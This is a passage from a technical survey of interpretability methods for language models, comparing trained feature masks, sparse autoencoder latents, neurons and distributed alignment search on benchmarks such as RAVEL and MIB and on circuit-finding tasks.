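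The same trick can fix the size of the set. The forward pass opens the k gates with the largest values, rather than every gate above a threshold, and closes the rest. The researcher chooses k directly, so the mask needs no sparsity penalty and is easy to compare with a ranked set of the same size. A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary mask and keep the top k at the end. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) does this to select ten of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but the training does not optimise those ten heads jointly.

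Continuous sparsification, a pruning method by Pedro Savarese and co-authors, is nearly the same as DBM. It uses a sigmoid without noise and multiplies the sigmoid's input by a factor that grows during training, which is the same as dividing it by a falling temperature. The penalty applies to the gates themselves. The Gemma 9B report used this method for SAE latents.

| Gate | Value during training | Exactly 0 or 1 during training? | How to get the final set |
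| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBM | Sigmoid with falling temperature | Only approximately, near the end | Threshold |
| Continuous sparsification | Sigmoid with growing multiplier | Only approximately, near the end | Threshold |
| Hard concrete | Noisy sigmoid, stretched and clipped | Often | Remove the noise, then threshold |
| Straight-through | Rounded value, with a smooth gradient | Always | Threshold or top k |

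### From removing parts to replacing their values

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, which trains masks to explain a model's decisions. A small network takes the model's hidden states and predicts which input tokens are unnecessary, and DiffMask replaces those tokens with a learned baseline vector. The training objective is to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the output within a fixed distance of the original. An automatically adjusted multiplier enforces this limit, so the researcher sets the allowed change in output instead of λ. A variant masks hidden states instead of tokens.

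DiffMask predicts the mask partly to avoid a problem with searching for the smallest sufficient set. In a toy task, a model had to say whether a sequence contained more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search found that keeping a single 8 was enough to preserve the answer "yes", although the model had counted all the 8s and 1s. DiffMask kept all of them. A mask that preserves an output can therefore misrepresent the computation if it is chosen using facts specific to one example.

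Csordás and colleagues learned one mask over individual weights for a whole task. For example, they trained small networks to do two separate additions, a + b and c + d, then searched for the weights needed for each. They found that the networks had learned addition separately for each pair. When they kept only the weights in the first addition's mask, accuracy on that addition stayed at 100%. When they removed only those weights, it fell to 20% in a feed-forward network and 2% in a recurrent one, while accuracy on the second addition stayed at 94% and 100%.

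Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, applied hard concrete masks to the language model BERT to find parts of it that could perform tasks such as labelling words as nouns or verbs. They trained a classifier on the output at the same time. They kept λ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it fixed. As a control, they also ran the procedure on random networks. On the word-labelling task, the procedure reached 93.4% with the trained BERT and 71.5% with entirely random weights. A high score after mask training is therefore weak evidence without such a control.

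All three groups blanked out or removed the parts their masks rejected, so the resulting masks show which parts are enough to preserve a behaviour. A patching mask instead shows which parts are enough to change the behaviour in a predicted way when their values come from another input.

### Davies and colleagues: finding where a model copies a variable

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) combined mask training with source values in this way. They studied how LLaMA-13B solves arithmetic problems whose prompts first assign numbers to x and y. They suspected that some components copy the value of x to the last token and others then combine it with y.

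Their candidates were the model's 1,600 attention heads and 40 feed-forward networks, 1,640 components in total. They patched only what each component adds at the last token. They specified what patching the right components should do with two requirements, or desiderata:

- If the source prompt has a different value of x, the model should give the source prompt's answer.
- If the source prompt has a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, the answer should stay the same, because copying x works the same way for both operations.

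They used 90 training examples and 90 test examples. Their gates were plain numbers clipped between 0 and 1, and training alternated between the two requirements. The loss was the difference between the scores (logits) of the two possible answers instead of the cross-entropy. The penalty, weighted by λ = 0.03, grew with the square root of how far each component was patched. Such a penalty is larger for two half-patched components than for one fully patched one, which pushes gates toward 0 or 1. Rounding the gates at the end usually had little effect on the scores.

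The final mask patched nine attention heads and one feed-forward network. The table shows the percentage of test problems for which the answer had the required first digit.

| Mask | New value of x (+, −) | New operation (+, −) | New value of x (×) | New operation (+, ×) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing patched | 18 | 91 | 11 | 93 |
| Trained on the first requirement only | 93 | 11 | 82 | 13 |
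| Trained on both | 84 | 82 | 84 | 91 |

With only the first requirement, training also selected ten components, but they were all feed-forward networks, mostly in late layers. These probably write the finished answer. Replacing that answer satisfies the first requirement but violates the second, because changing the operation also changes the answer. Only one component appears in both sets, so adding the second requirement led training to select a different part of the computation. The set selected with both requirements also worked for multiplication, which was not in the training data.

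Each percentage comes from at most 90 test examples, so the 84% figure has a standard error of at least four points. Davies and colleagues also chose λ using scores on held-out problems, so those scores may be slightly too high.

### Rewarding cause and isolation together

Huang and colleagues built the same idea into the loss for RAVEL. Ordinary DBM training uses only prompts about the target attribute, so it rewards cause and ignores isolation. Their multi-task version adds a cross-entropy term for each of the other n attributes, with the base's own value as the label:

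loss = loss_cause + (1/n) × Σ loss_isolation,j

If the target is the country, a gate that changes Paris's language to Japanese now raises the loss even if it also helps to produce "Japan". The loss therefore penalizes patching too much, which may be why this version generally worked best without a sparsity penalty.

Across the five types of entity, the multi-task loss raised the average of the cause and isolation scores from 52.2 to 53.7 on unseen entities and from 49.8 to 53.9 on unseen prompts. It worked well on unseen cities, where isolation rose from 52.6 to 63.8 and cause fell only from 61.0 to 59.9. But on unseen Nobel laureates the average fell from 57.8 to 52.3, because isolation dropped from 83.2 to 64.7 while cause rose only from 32.5 to 39.9.

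The results for individual attributes help to explain this. The single-task mask for the year of a laureate's award had an isolation of 91.8 and a cause of 0.7, so its patch did almost nothing on unseen people. The multi-task mask changed some award years (cause of 19.3) but also disturbed much else (isolation of 40.8). The two versions usually had different penalties, so part of the difference may come from the size of the mask rather than the loss.

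Zhang and colleagues tried another way of separating two attributes, in this case the sentiment of a film review and the film's genre. They trained a mask for each attribute on BERT at the same time, with a penalty for every position that both masks kept. Their training data came in triples, where the first review shared its sentiment with the second and its genre with the third, and they trained each mask to bring the pair that matched on its attribute closer together. The version that masked weights reached 88.0% on sentiment, and a classifier could still read the genre from its output 72.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Chance is 50%, so much of the genre information remained. The test also measures only what a classifier can read, which may not match what a patch would change.

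### Two redundant features

A small example shows something mask training can do that ranking cannot, and also how mask training can fail. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features has its base value, and 0 if both have their source values. The aim is to find the features that bring the output to 0.

Patching either feature alone changes nothing, so a single-feature ranking gives both a score of zero. Attribution patching also gives both a score of zero, because the derivative on the base input is zero. De Cao and colleagues mention this weakness of testing features one at a time. A greedy search, which adds the best single feature at each step, has no basis for starting with either of the two.

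Now let m₁ and m₂ be the gates themselves, clipped to the range from 0 to 1 as in Davies and colleagues' method. Suppose the output falls smoothly as 1 − m₁m₂. With a penalty on both gates, the loss is

loss = 1 − m₁m₂ + λ(m₁ + m₂),

and its derivative with respect to m₁ is λ − m₂. Gradient descent therefore opens the first gate whenever the second is open by more than λ, and the other way round.

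| Starting value of both gates | λ | Derivative at the start | Final gates | Final loss | Loss with both patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In the first case, both gates rise to 1, and training finds the pair that scoring features one at a time had missed. In the second, both gates fall to 0 and training ends with a loss of 1.0, although patching both features would give a loss of 0.6. Gradient descent does not get from the empty set to the pair because it would first have to cross a region where the loss is higher.

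When the two gates start at different values and the training steps are small, both gates open if their average starting value is above λ and close if it is below.

Making the gates random does not remove the trap, because if they open independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected loss is 1 − p₁p₂ + λ(p₁ + p₂), the same formula with probabilities in place of gate values. Raising λ gradually, as Cao and colleagues did, helps. With λ = 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to m₁ is −m₂, and the reverse holds for m₂, so both gates rise from any positive starting values. Once both have reached 1, raising λ to 0.3 does not close them.

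The problem gets worse with more redundancy. If five features must all be patched and every gate starts at 0.5, the derivative is λ − 0.5⁴, so the gates rise only if λ is below 0.0625, even though patching all five is better than patching none for any λ below 0.2. A reader of *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* raised the same concern, comparing the method to lasso, a regression technique with a sparsity penalty. Lasso tends to pick one representative from a group of interacting variables, or to miss the group if its members have weak effects on their own.

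### How mask training fails

A mask's score can drop when its gates are rounded to 0 or 1. For example, an answer might change only when three features together push it by at least 2.5, where fully patching each feature contributes a push of 2. Gates of 0.45 give a total push of 2.7, which is enough to change the answer. Rounding sets all three gates to 0, so the patch has no effect. A large gap between the scores before and after rounding indicates this failure. A slower temperature schedule, or a gate that often takes the values 0 and 1 during training, may reduce the gap.

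**A mask can stay dense without a sparsity penalty.** Chaudhary and Geiger trained masks for country and continent in GPT-2 small with a loss that had no sparsity penalty. In layer 1, the mask for country patched 89% of the neurons. The country changed as intended in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed correct in only 46%, and some of those cases were probably pairs of cities on the same continent. Patching every neuron would give a similar result. The mask was this dense even though the training data included prompts about both attributes, so the isolation part of a loss does not always keep a mask small.

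A mask's density is easier to overlook with SAE latents. With the best SAE tested, the country mask at the same layer patched only 1.5% of all latents. But 97.7% were inactive and another 0.6% were active and unpatched, so the mask patched about 70% of the active latents. A fair measure of a mask's size should count only features whose values the patch can change.

**Gates for inactive latents may stay at their starting values.** If a latent is zero on both the base and the source input, z_source,i − z_base,i is zero, and the cross-entropy has no gradient for its gate. Without a penalty on the gate values, the gate of a latent that is inactive on all the training pairs therefore never changes, and rounding may count the latent as selected. This makes no difference on the training pairs, but a new input may activate the latent, and the patch will then overwrite it even though training gave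 no evidence for selecting it. Researchers can find these gates by checking which ones never received a gradient, and close them before testing. A penalty closes them automatically.

**The result depends on the penalty.** In Huang and colleagues' experiments, patching more dimensions generally raised cause and lowered isolation, so the choice of λ partly determines which of the two scores is high. Davies and colleagues trained masks with a range of penalties and found that masks needed about ten components to score high on both requirements. Patching fewer often failed to transfer the new value of x. Plotting scores against mask size, as they did, is more informative than reporting one setting.

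Masks trained with different values of the penalty λ can select related sets of latents. The Gemma 9B report trained ten masks with different penalties, and latents in the smaller sets were nearly always in the larger ones too. This overlap makes it less likely that the smaller sets were artifacts of a particular λ, but all ten masks could still have missed the same group of redundant latents.

**The result depends on the starting values.** This happens in the trap above and also when two features are interchangeable. If patching either feature alone is enough to change the output, the loss is (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + λ(m₁ + m₂). With λ = 0.1 and starting values of 0.52 and 0.48, the first gate eventually rises to 1 and the second falls to 0. Swapping the starting values swaps the outcome. The selected feature does change the output, but we can't infer the other feature's importance from its omission.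 With identical starting values, both gates settle at 0.9, and rounding selects both features although one would be enough.

Without an exhaustive search, it is hard to tell how often training misses the best set. De Cao and colleagues were able to run one for a small sentiment classifier, where the candidates were the words of a single sentence. They trained a separate hard concrete mask for each sentence and compared it with the exact search result. The masks were optimal for only 32.7% of sentences, although they agreed fairly well word by word, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 86%. REINFORCE, an older method that estimates gradients by trial and error, reached the optimum for 8.8%. With thousands of features instead of a few dozen words, training probably finds a good set more often than the best one.

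## Choosing the basis the mask selects from

A mask can select only from the features in its basis. If every neuron that helps to store a city's country also helps to store its continent, training cannot find a set of neurons to intervene on that changes one without affecting the other. To measure how much the choice of basis matters, researchers keep the mask training the same and change the basis.

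The original RAVEL results did not allow this comparison for SAEs. Huang and colleagues trained masks over neurons but, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, chose SAE latents with a linear probe. A low SAE score could therefore be due to the latents themselves or to how they were chosen.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger removed this ambiguity in 2024 by training the same kind of mask in every basis. They used 40 cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent GPT-2 small could identify, and they patched the residual stream at the city's name. The model is weak, so every prompt began with five solved examples.

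The researchers compared neurons with four public SAEs. The Bloom SAE has the basic form, and the OpenAI SAE keeps only the k largest latents on each input. The two Apollo SAEs were trained with an extra term that keeps the language model's output close to the original, and one of them also had a term that keeps activations in later layers close to the original. For DAS, they trained the directions and the mask together.

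The table gives the results, in percent, at layer 1 when the target was the country. The last column shows how often the model still answered correctly when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation and nothing was patched.

| Basis | Country changed (cause) | Continent kept (isolation) | Average | Correct after reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
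| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| Apollo SAE (output and later layers) | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |
| Apollo SAE (output only) | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |

The neurons' average of 71 comes from the dense mask described earlier, which patched 89% of them. When the target was the continent instead of the country, the neuron mask patched 12%. The country then stayed correct in 97% of cases, and the continent changed as intended in 48%. With either target, the country was nearly always correct and the continent was correct about half the time. The two neuron masks at layer 5 showed the same pattern, with the continent correct in 49% and 46% of cases.

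Patching every neuron for the country and none for the continent would produce the same numbers if the two cities share a continent in about 47% of the pairs. The neuron masks may therefore not have separated country from continent at all.

The OpenAI SAE's score of 73 has the same weakness, with 51% for the continent. Its two-point lead over neurons is also within sampling error, since the test set had only about 320 interventions per target.

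The Apollo figures are inconsistent. A model that answers 1% of questions correctly after reconstruction should not give the intended country in 86% of patched runs, so the two tests may have differed in more than the patch. The DAS result is much clearer. Both scores are above 90, which shows that GPT-2 small stores the two facts in directions that a patch can separate.

### Why a rotation can help

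DAS can succeed where every set of neurons fails. Suppose, for example, that two neurons together store a city's country and continent. Raising both by one unit moves the country by one unit, and raising the first while lowering the second by the same amount moves the continent by one unit. If Tokyo differs from Paris by 3 units of country and 1 unit of continent, the first neuron differs by 3 + 1 = 4 and the second by 3 − 1 = 2.

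A patch for the country should move the country by 3 and the continent by 0. There are only four sets of neurons to choose from.

| Neurons patched | Country moves by | Continent moves by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First (+4) | 2 | 2 |
| Second (+2) | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 3 | 1 |

None of them works. DAS can rotate the axes so that one is the direction in which both neurons rise together. Patching that axis alone moves the country by 3 and the continent by 0. An SAE could do the same if it had learned a latent for this direction, but its training doesn't require it to learn one.

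### Five methods on the same tasks

Mueller and colleagues greatly broadened the comparison in the causal variable track of MIB. Each entry consists of a location in the model, a function that turns the activation there into features, its inverse, and a list of the features that carry a given variable. All entries use the same pairs of inputs, and the final score comes from a private test set.

As baselines, the researchers trained DAS and masks over neurons, principal components and SAE latents, and also patched the full vector. The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. At each layer the researchers tried a few token positions and kept the best one. They discarded examples that the model answered wrongly without a patch.

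Two of the tasks, MCQA and ARC (Easy), use multiple-choice questions. MCQA prompts contain the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), while ARC (Easy) has school science questions. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct option is second in the base prompt, with the letter B, and fourth in the source prompt, with the letter K. The same pair of prompts can then distinguish the two variables, because patching the position should make the model answer D, the letter of the fourth option in the base prompt, while patching the answer letter should make it answer K.

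The table shows IIA averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first four columns are for Gemma-2-2B and the last is for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | ARC: answer | ARC: position | MCQA: position | RAVEL: continent | Addition: carried one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
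| Mask over principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE latents | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

The position variable is a more useful test of the basis than the answer variable. On the answer variable, masked neurons reach 99 at their best layer and DAS reaches 94, but patching the full vector reaches 100. At some layer the last token evidently holds the answer and nothing else that affects the output, so a method doesn't have to separate the answer from anything. A neuron mask can copy the full patch by opening every gate, while DAS replaces only a fixed number of directions, so the higher neuron score doesn't show that neurons are the better basis. On the position variable, patching the full vector scores no more than 77 at any layer of Gemma-2-2B, and DAS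 beats the neuron mask by 8 or 9 points at the best layer.

Averaging over layers avoids choosing a single layer that gives good results by chance, but it includes layers where the patched token does not carry the variable. Every method must fail at those layers, so including them probably makes the gaps between methods look smaller without changing their order.

Neurons had a higher average IIA across layers than SAE latents in all 16 combinations of task, model and variable where both were scored. The gap ranged from 1 to 14 points and averaged about 7. At the best layer, SAE latents were ahead in three of the 16, each by one point. DAS had the highest layer average everywhere except on the carry variable in Gemma-2-2B, where every method was at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not use this variable at all, or may store it in a way that no set of directions captures.

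Mueller and colleagues' scores don't quite support their description of SAE latents as the worst choice apart from the full vector. SAE latents beat principal components by 1 to 3 points on all six RAVEL averages, and by about 15 on the answer variable in MCQA. The researchers attribute the weak MCQA result for principal components to the small dataset of about 100 examples. A few hundred activation vectors can define at most a few hundred components, and a vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the mask may have been unable to select part of each activation.

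The basis mattered less for indirect object identification, where the researchers patched four attention heads in GPT-2 small. The score is the squared error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name over the other, so lower is better. For the position of the repeated name, DAS scored 2.20, masked neurons 2.22, masked principal components 2.24 and whole heads 2.45. DAS led more clearly for the name itself, scoring 2.08 against 2.35 for masked neurons. GPT-2's heads may already keep position fairly separate from other information, in which case a better basis would improve the score only slightly.

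Mueller and colleagues did not tune the settings exhaustively, and they trained all these masks without a sparsity penalty, so the selected sets could be large and could differ in size. The scores therefore show how well a mask can do in each basis, but not how many features it needs.

### What an SAE cannot transfer

Masked SAE latents can do worse than the full vector, which is odd because one would expect the mask to do at least as well by selecting every latent. At the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, masked latents score 70 on the position in ARC and 65 in MCQA, while the full vector scores 74 and 77.

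The reconstruction error prevents this. Since Mueller and colleagues add back the base input's error, opening every gate gives

h_new = Dec(z_source) + e_base = h_source − e_source + e_base.

This differs from h_source by e_base − e_source, because the SAE's reconstruction error still comes from the base input. If some of the position information the model uses is in that error, no mask over the latents can transfer it. A mask over neurons doesn't have this limit. Incomplete training could also explain the low scores.

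The size of an SAE's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much the error matters. Chaudhary and Geiger tested SAEs at layer 5 of GPT-2 small by replacing the activations with their reconstructions on the country prompts. The OpenAI SAE had a mean squared error of 644, and the model still answered correctly in 88% of cases. The figures were 937 and 77% for the Bloom SAE, and about 2,400 and 83 to 84% for the Apollo SAEs. The Apollo SAEs preserved more knowledge than the Bloom SAE despite an error two and a half times as large, probably because their training penalised changes in the model's output. Even a small error can matter if it contains the fact a researcher wants to patch.

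### Two hundred SAEs under one mask test

Karvonen and colleagues used mask training to compare SAEs with each other. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Their version of RAVEL uses three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. For each attribute, a mask is trained on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation, and scored on 3,000 others. As an upper reference, they trained DAS and a mask together, which reached 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This combination has many more trainable parameters, so they trained it for ten passes through the data instead of two.

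SAEs with more active latents per input generally did better, and the best scores came from SAEs with more than 400. Researchers usually train SAEs to have 20 to 200, because people find those latents easiest to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into the same latent. Another possible reason is that SAEs with more active latents reconstruct the activation more accurately, which would matter because this test omits the reconstruction error from the patched activation.

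The type of SAE also mattered. At the largest size, 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs did best within the usual range of sparsity. They use nested groups of latents to learn general and specific concepts at the same time. Basic ReLU SAEs did worse than every other type.

Feature absorption may explain part of this difference. Every input about Japan is also about Asia, so an SAE can make its code sparser by learning one latent for "Japan" and another for "Asia, except Japan". The Japan latent then has to represent the continent too. Patching it from Tokyo into Paris would change Paris's continent as well as its country, and no mask over those latents could separate the two changes. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse as SAEs grew, except in Matryoshka SAEs, where it hardly changed.

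### How many latents a mask selects

People choose SAE latents largely because they can read them, but reading them is practical only if the mask selects few. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran SAEBench's mask test for the country a city is in on three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 latents.

| SAE type | Latents selected | Share of all latents | Selected and active in at least eight contexts |
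| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 12,900 | 19.7% | 7,715 |
| TopK | 2,828 | 4.3% | 1,167 |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 5.6% | 1,750 |

A person spending a minute per latent would need about 47 hours to read even the smallest of these sets. The sets also differ in size by a factor of more than four, although the model, the layer and the attribute were the same. Their size therefore depends on the SAE and the training at least as much as on how the model stores countries.

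A large set may be reasonable, because different countries may have different latents and only those active on the base or source input affect a given patch. But between 40% and 59% of the selected latents were active in fewer than eight contexts, so there was little data to train their gates, and some of the gates may have stayed near their starting values.

A selected latent may also have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed each latent in many contexts and recorded how the output scores changed. Few latents pushed the output in the same direction every time. The effects of the country latents had more structure than those of latents involved in tasks such as copying a word, but still usually spanned several directions. A mask trained on one set of prompts may therefore include latents that act differently on another set.

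### Directions computed from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a basis from labelled examples without using gradients. Their task was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They described each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name (the correct answer), and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute they computed one vector,

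u_value = mean activation on prompts with that value − mean activation on all prompts.

They call the collection of these vectors a supervised dictionary. The overall mean plus three of the vectors, one per attribute, gives a good approximation of an activation. To change the correct answer from Mary to Alice, the researchers subtract the vector for Mary and add the one for Alice:

h_new = h − u_Mary + u_Alice

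The new value is an average over many prompts, whereas ordinary patching takes it from one source input. Averages worked because the three attributes were independent in the dataset. If one name appeared first more often than another, its vector would also contain some information about position. Makelov and colleagues recommend linear regression in such cases.

To judge an edit, they compared the model's answer with its answer when they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that had the new value. Edits made with the supervised dictionary gave the same answer as this full replacement in more than 80% of cases at every stage of the circuit they tested. For the repeated name, the unedited model often gave that answer too, so agreement on that attribute is weak evidence that an edit worked.

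SAEs did less well, even though Makelov and colleagues chose latents separately for each prompt, an easier task than choosing one set for all prompts, as a mask must. They used a greedy search for the few latents whose removal or addition brought the activation closest to the target. With SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, changing up to six latents could edit which name comes first and, to a small extent, the correct answer. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more latents for a detectable effect, and did about as well as task SAEs with random directions. The search minimised the distance between activations, so one that minimised the error in the output might have found better edits.

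Makelov and colleagues also found concepts that were largely missing from an SAE. One attention head uses both names, and removing either name's information changes the model's preference by a similar amount. The SAEs had clear latents for many values of the correct answer but few for the repeated name, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the correct answer's signal in the activations, more latents for the repeated name appeared. An SAE may omit a concept the model uses because the same activation contains another concept with a slightly stronger signal. The researchers also found that the SAEs split an attribute with only two values across many latents, most of them hard to interpret.

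### Learning the basis with non-linear functions

DAS only rotates the activation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition to beat MIB's baselines, held by a workshop on interpreting language models. In the causal variable track, one team entered two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other also adds a small feed-forward network that it uses only during training.

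Both methods improved on DAS for RAVEL in Llama-3.1-8B. For country, the average score across layers rose from 58 to 70 with either method, and the best layer's score rose from 64 to 79 with tanh alone and to 78 with the network. Continent and language improved by 8 or 9 points on average. Gains on MCQA were smaller, at 0 to 4 points. On the carry variable, the tanh version scored 53 and DAS scored 54, so a slightly more flexible basis did not reveal the missing variable.

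Arad and colleagues warn that such gains need further checks. A flexible enough function could compute the variable itself, and the patch would then work even if the model had never represented that variable. For example, a city's country could seem to be stored in a layer that holds only the city's name, because the added function had learned to look up the country. The tanh version did as well as the larger network on RAVEL, which suggests that the gains there did not depend on the network's extra capacity, but this result doesn't rule out the problem.

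### Is it fair to compare SAEs with DAS?

One objection to these comparisons is that DAS learns its directions from examples of the concept on which it is tested, while an SAE is trained only on activations and has to work for every concept at once. Mueller and colleagues accept this and say it is unsurprising that DAS does better. DAS also has far more parameters to train. With 100 directions in Gemma-2-2B, it would have 230,400, compared with 2,304 for a mask over neurons, so it can fit the training pairs more closely.

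The objection explains why SAEs do worse than DAS, but not why they do worse than neurons. Neurons and principal components are also defined without information about the concept, and the mask is trained on the same labels in all three bases. If SAEs separated concepts better than the model's own coordinates do, a mask over SAE features should have outperformed a mask over neurons.

Neuron masks may win partly because neurons lose no information and because a mask can patch most of them. The 89% in GPT-2 small is an extreme case. Neither Chaudhary and Geiger nor Mueller and colleagues held the number of patched features equal across bases, so SAE latents might still win among small sets. Makelov and colleagues' results with few edits give little support for this possibility in SAEs trained on ordinary text, although their SAEs were early and not thoroughly tuned.

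The choice also depends on what the researcher already has. DAS requires a hypothesis and labelled pairs for every new variable, and that hypothesis is the only description of the directions it finds. An SAE is trained without labels, and its latents can be reused for many questions, including ones nobody had thought of when it was trained. MIB does not measure how well a method discovers new variables, because each of its tasks starts with a variable that a person has already named.

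## Learned, ranked and hand-chosen sets compared

To compare ways of selecting features, a researcher should keep the basis fixed and change only the selection method. In practice, other things often change too, and they can affect the score as much as the selection method does.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of circuits, which patch the other way round. The researcher keeps the selected parts at their base values and patches everything else. If the model still behaves normally, the selected parts are enough to produce the behaviour. The usual score is faithfulness,

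f = (m(set) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer when it keeps only the selected parts, no parts or all parts. Suppose the whole model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 4 logits, the fully patched model has no preference, and the model with only the selected parts prefers "Mary" by 3. Then f is 0.75. A value above 1 means that the selected parts prefer the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, which can happen when patching removes parts that pushed against it.

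### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A larger set usually preserves more of the behaviour, so researchers should compare sets of the same size, preferably at several sizes. The result also depends on how size is counted. Mueller and colleagues count edges, which are connections from one component's output to a later component's input, and they count a selected component as all of its outgoing edges. Sets of whole components therefore look large and score badly at any given size, even if they contain only a few components for a person to read.

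A fair comparison also needs the same kind of patch for both methods. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replaced one component's activation in GPT-2 small with a value that doesn't depend on the input, and measured how much the model's output changed on indirect object identification. They compared zero, the average activation, the activation from a random prompt, and the constant that does the least damage, which they found by gradient descent. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the average. They conclude that most of the damage from the usual replacements comes from feeding misleading information to later layers, rather than losing what the component computed.

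The ranking of components also depends on the kind of patch. Li and Janson ranked components by patching in values from a similar prompt with different names, and compared this ranking with those from other patches. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeros, 0.83 for averages and 0.91 for the best constant. A method that selects components using one kind of patch is therefore at a disadvantage when it is scored with another, and the disadvantage can be large. Mueller and colleagues used the same attribution method with different patches to find circuits in GPT-2, and always scored the circuits by patching in values from a second prompt. The error was 0.03 when they had also found the circuit that way, and 0.29 when they had found it using averages.

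A comparison that uses SAE latents also needs to treat the reconstruction error the same way in both methods. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that if the error counts as a single part of the circuit, a worse SAE can appear to give a smaller circuit, because more information moves into that one part.

Learned masks and hand-chosen sets should be built from the same examples and scored on new ones. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that earlier circuit studies scored methods on the examples used to find the circuits. This probably favours learned masks, because training can fit quirks of those examples more easily than a person can.

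Finally, researchers should report how many alternatives they tried, whichever method they use. For hand-chosen sets, this means counting the sets they patched and rejected. For a learned mask, it means counting the penalties, starting values and training schedules they tried. Mueller and colleagues, for example, tried six penalties and chose one on a validation set. Ranking also involves choices, such as which score to use.

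### Masks and thresholds in Gemma 9B

The Gemma 9B study meets several of these conditions. The researchers placed four SAEs on the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and looked for latents that preserved the model's performance when the rest were replaced with their average values at the same token position. They selected latents either by training a mask or by keeping those whose effect, estimated with integrated gradients, was above a threshold. Both methods used the same latents, patch and score, and neither added the reconstruction error back.

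They used four tasks. Two required the model to predict the output of Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary or a position in a list. Some lookups fail, in which case the right answer is the start of an error message. The other two were subject–verb agreement across a relative clause and indirect object identification.

On every task, the mask recovered more performance than thresholding did, with fewer latents. The difference was larger for dictionary lookups than for subject–verb agreement. On dictionary lookups, thresholding never recovered more than half of the model's performance. One of the mask's circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents across all four SAEs. Indirect object identification required many more, because each name needs a separate latent in every SAE it passes through.

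This interim report gives most of its comparisons as curves without exact scores. The researchers don't mention separate test prompts in their description of the experiments. That matters because they trained the mask to match the model's preference between the right and wrong answers, then scored it on almost the same measure. The prompts also follow fixed templates, so a mask could do well by fitting the template.

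The mask had no advantage in a second test, in which the researchers removed the selected latents from the full model. On subject–verb agreement and dictionary lookups, removing either method's selection could reduce performance to nearly zero, and the thresholded sets sometimes reduced it slightly further. Redundancy may explain the difference between the two tests, since keeping one of two interchangeable latents is enough to preserve the behaviour, but destroying it requires removing both.

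Inspecting the small sets also helped researchers find a prompt on which the model fails. In the dictionary task, they noticed that the model relied on latents that respond to any repeated word, even one that isn't a key in the dictionary. They then wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value instead of a key, and asked for the entry under "Ethan". The model should have predicted an error message, but it gave this only 7.8% probability and gave the digit "1" 66%. This is a single published example, but it tests the circuit on a prompt unlike those used to find it.

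### Edge Pruning in GPT-2

Bhaskar and colleagues compared methods on edges instead of latents. Their method, Edge Pruning, trains a hard concrete gate for every edge in the model. When a gate is closed, its edge carries the value it would have on a similar prompt that has a different answer. Training keeps the model's output close to the original while gradually raising the share of closed gates.

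They compared it with two alternatives. ACDC, by Arthur Conmy and co-authors, tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks all edges with a single gradient estimate, as attribution patching does for features. The table shows results for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with 30 sentence templates and circuits that keep 3.4% of the edges. The error is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's.

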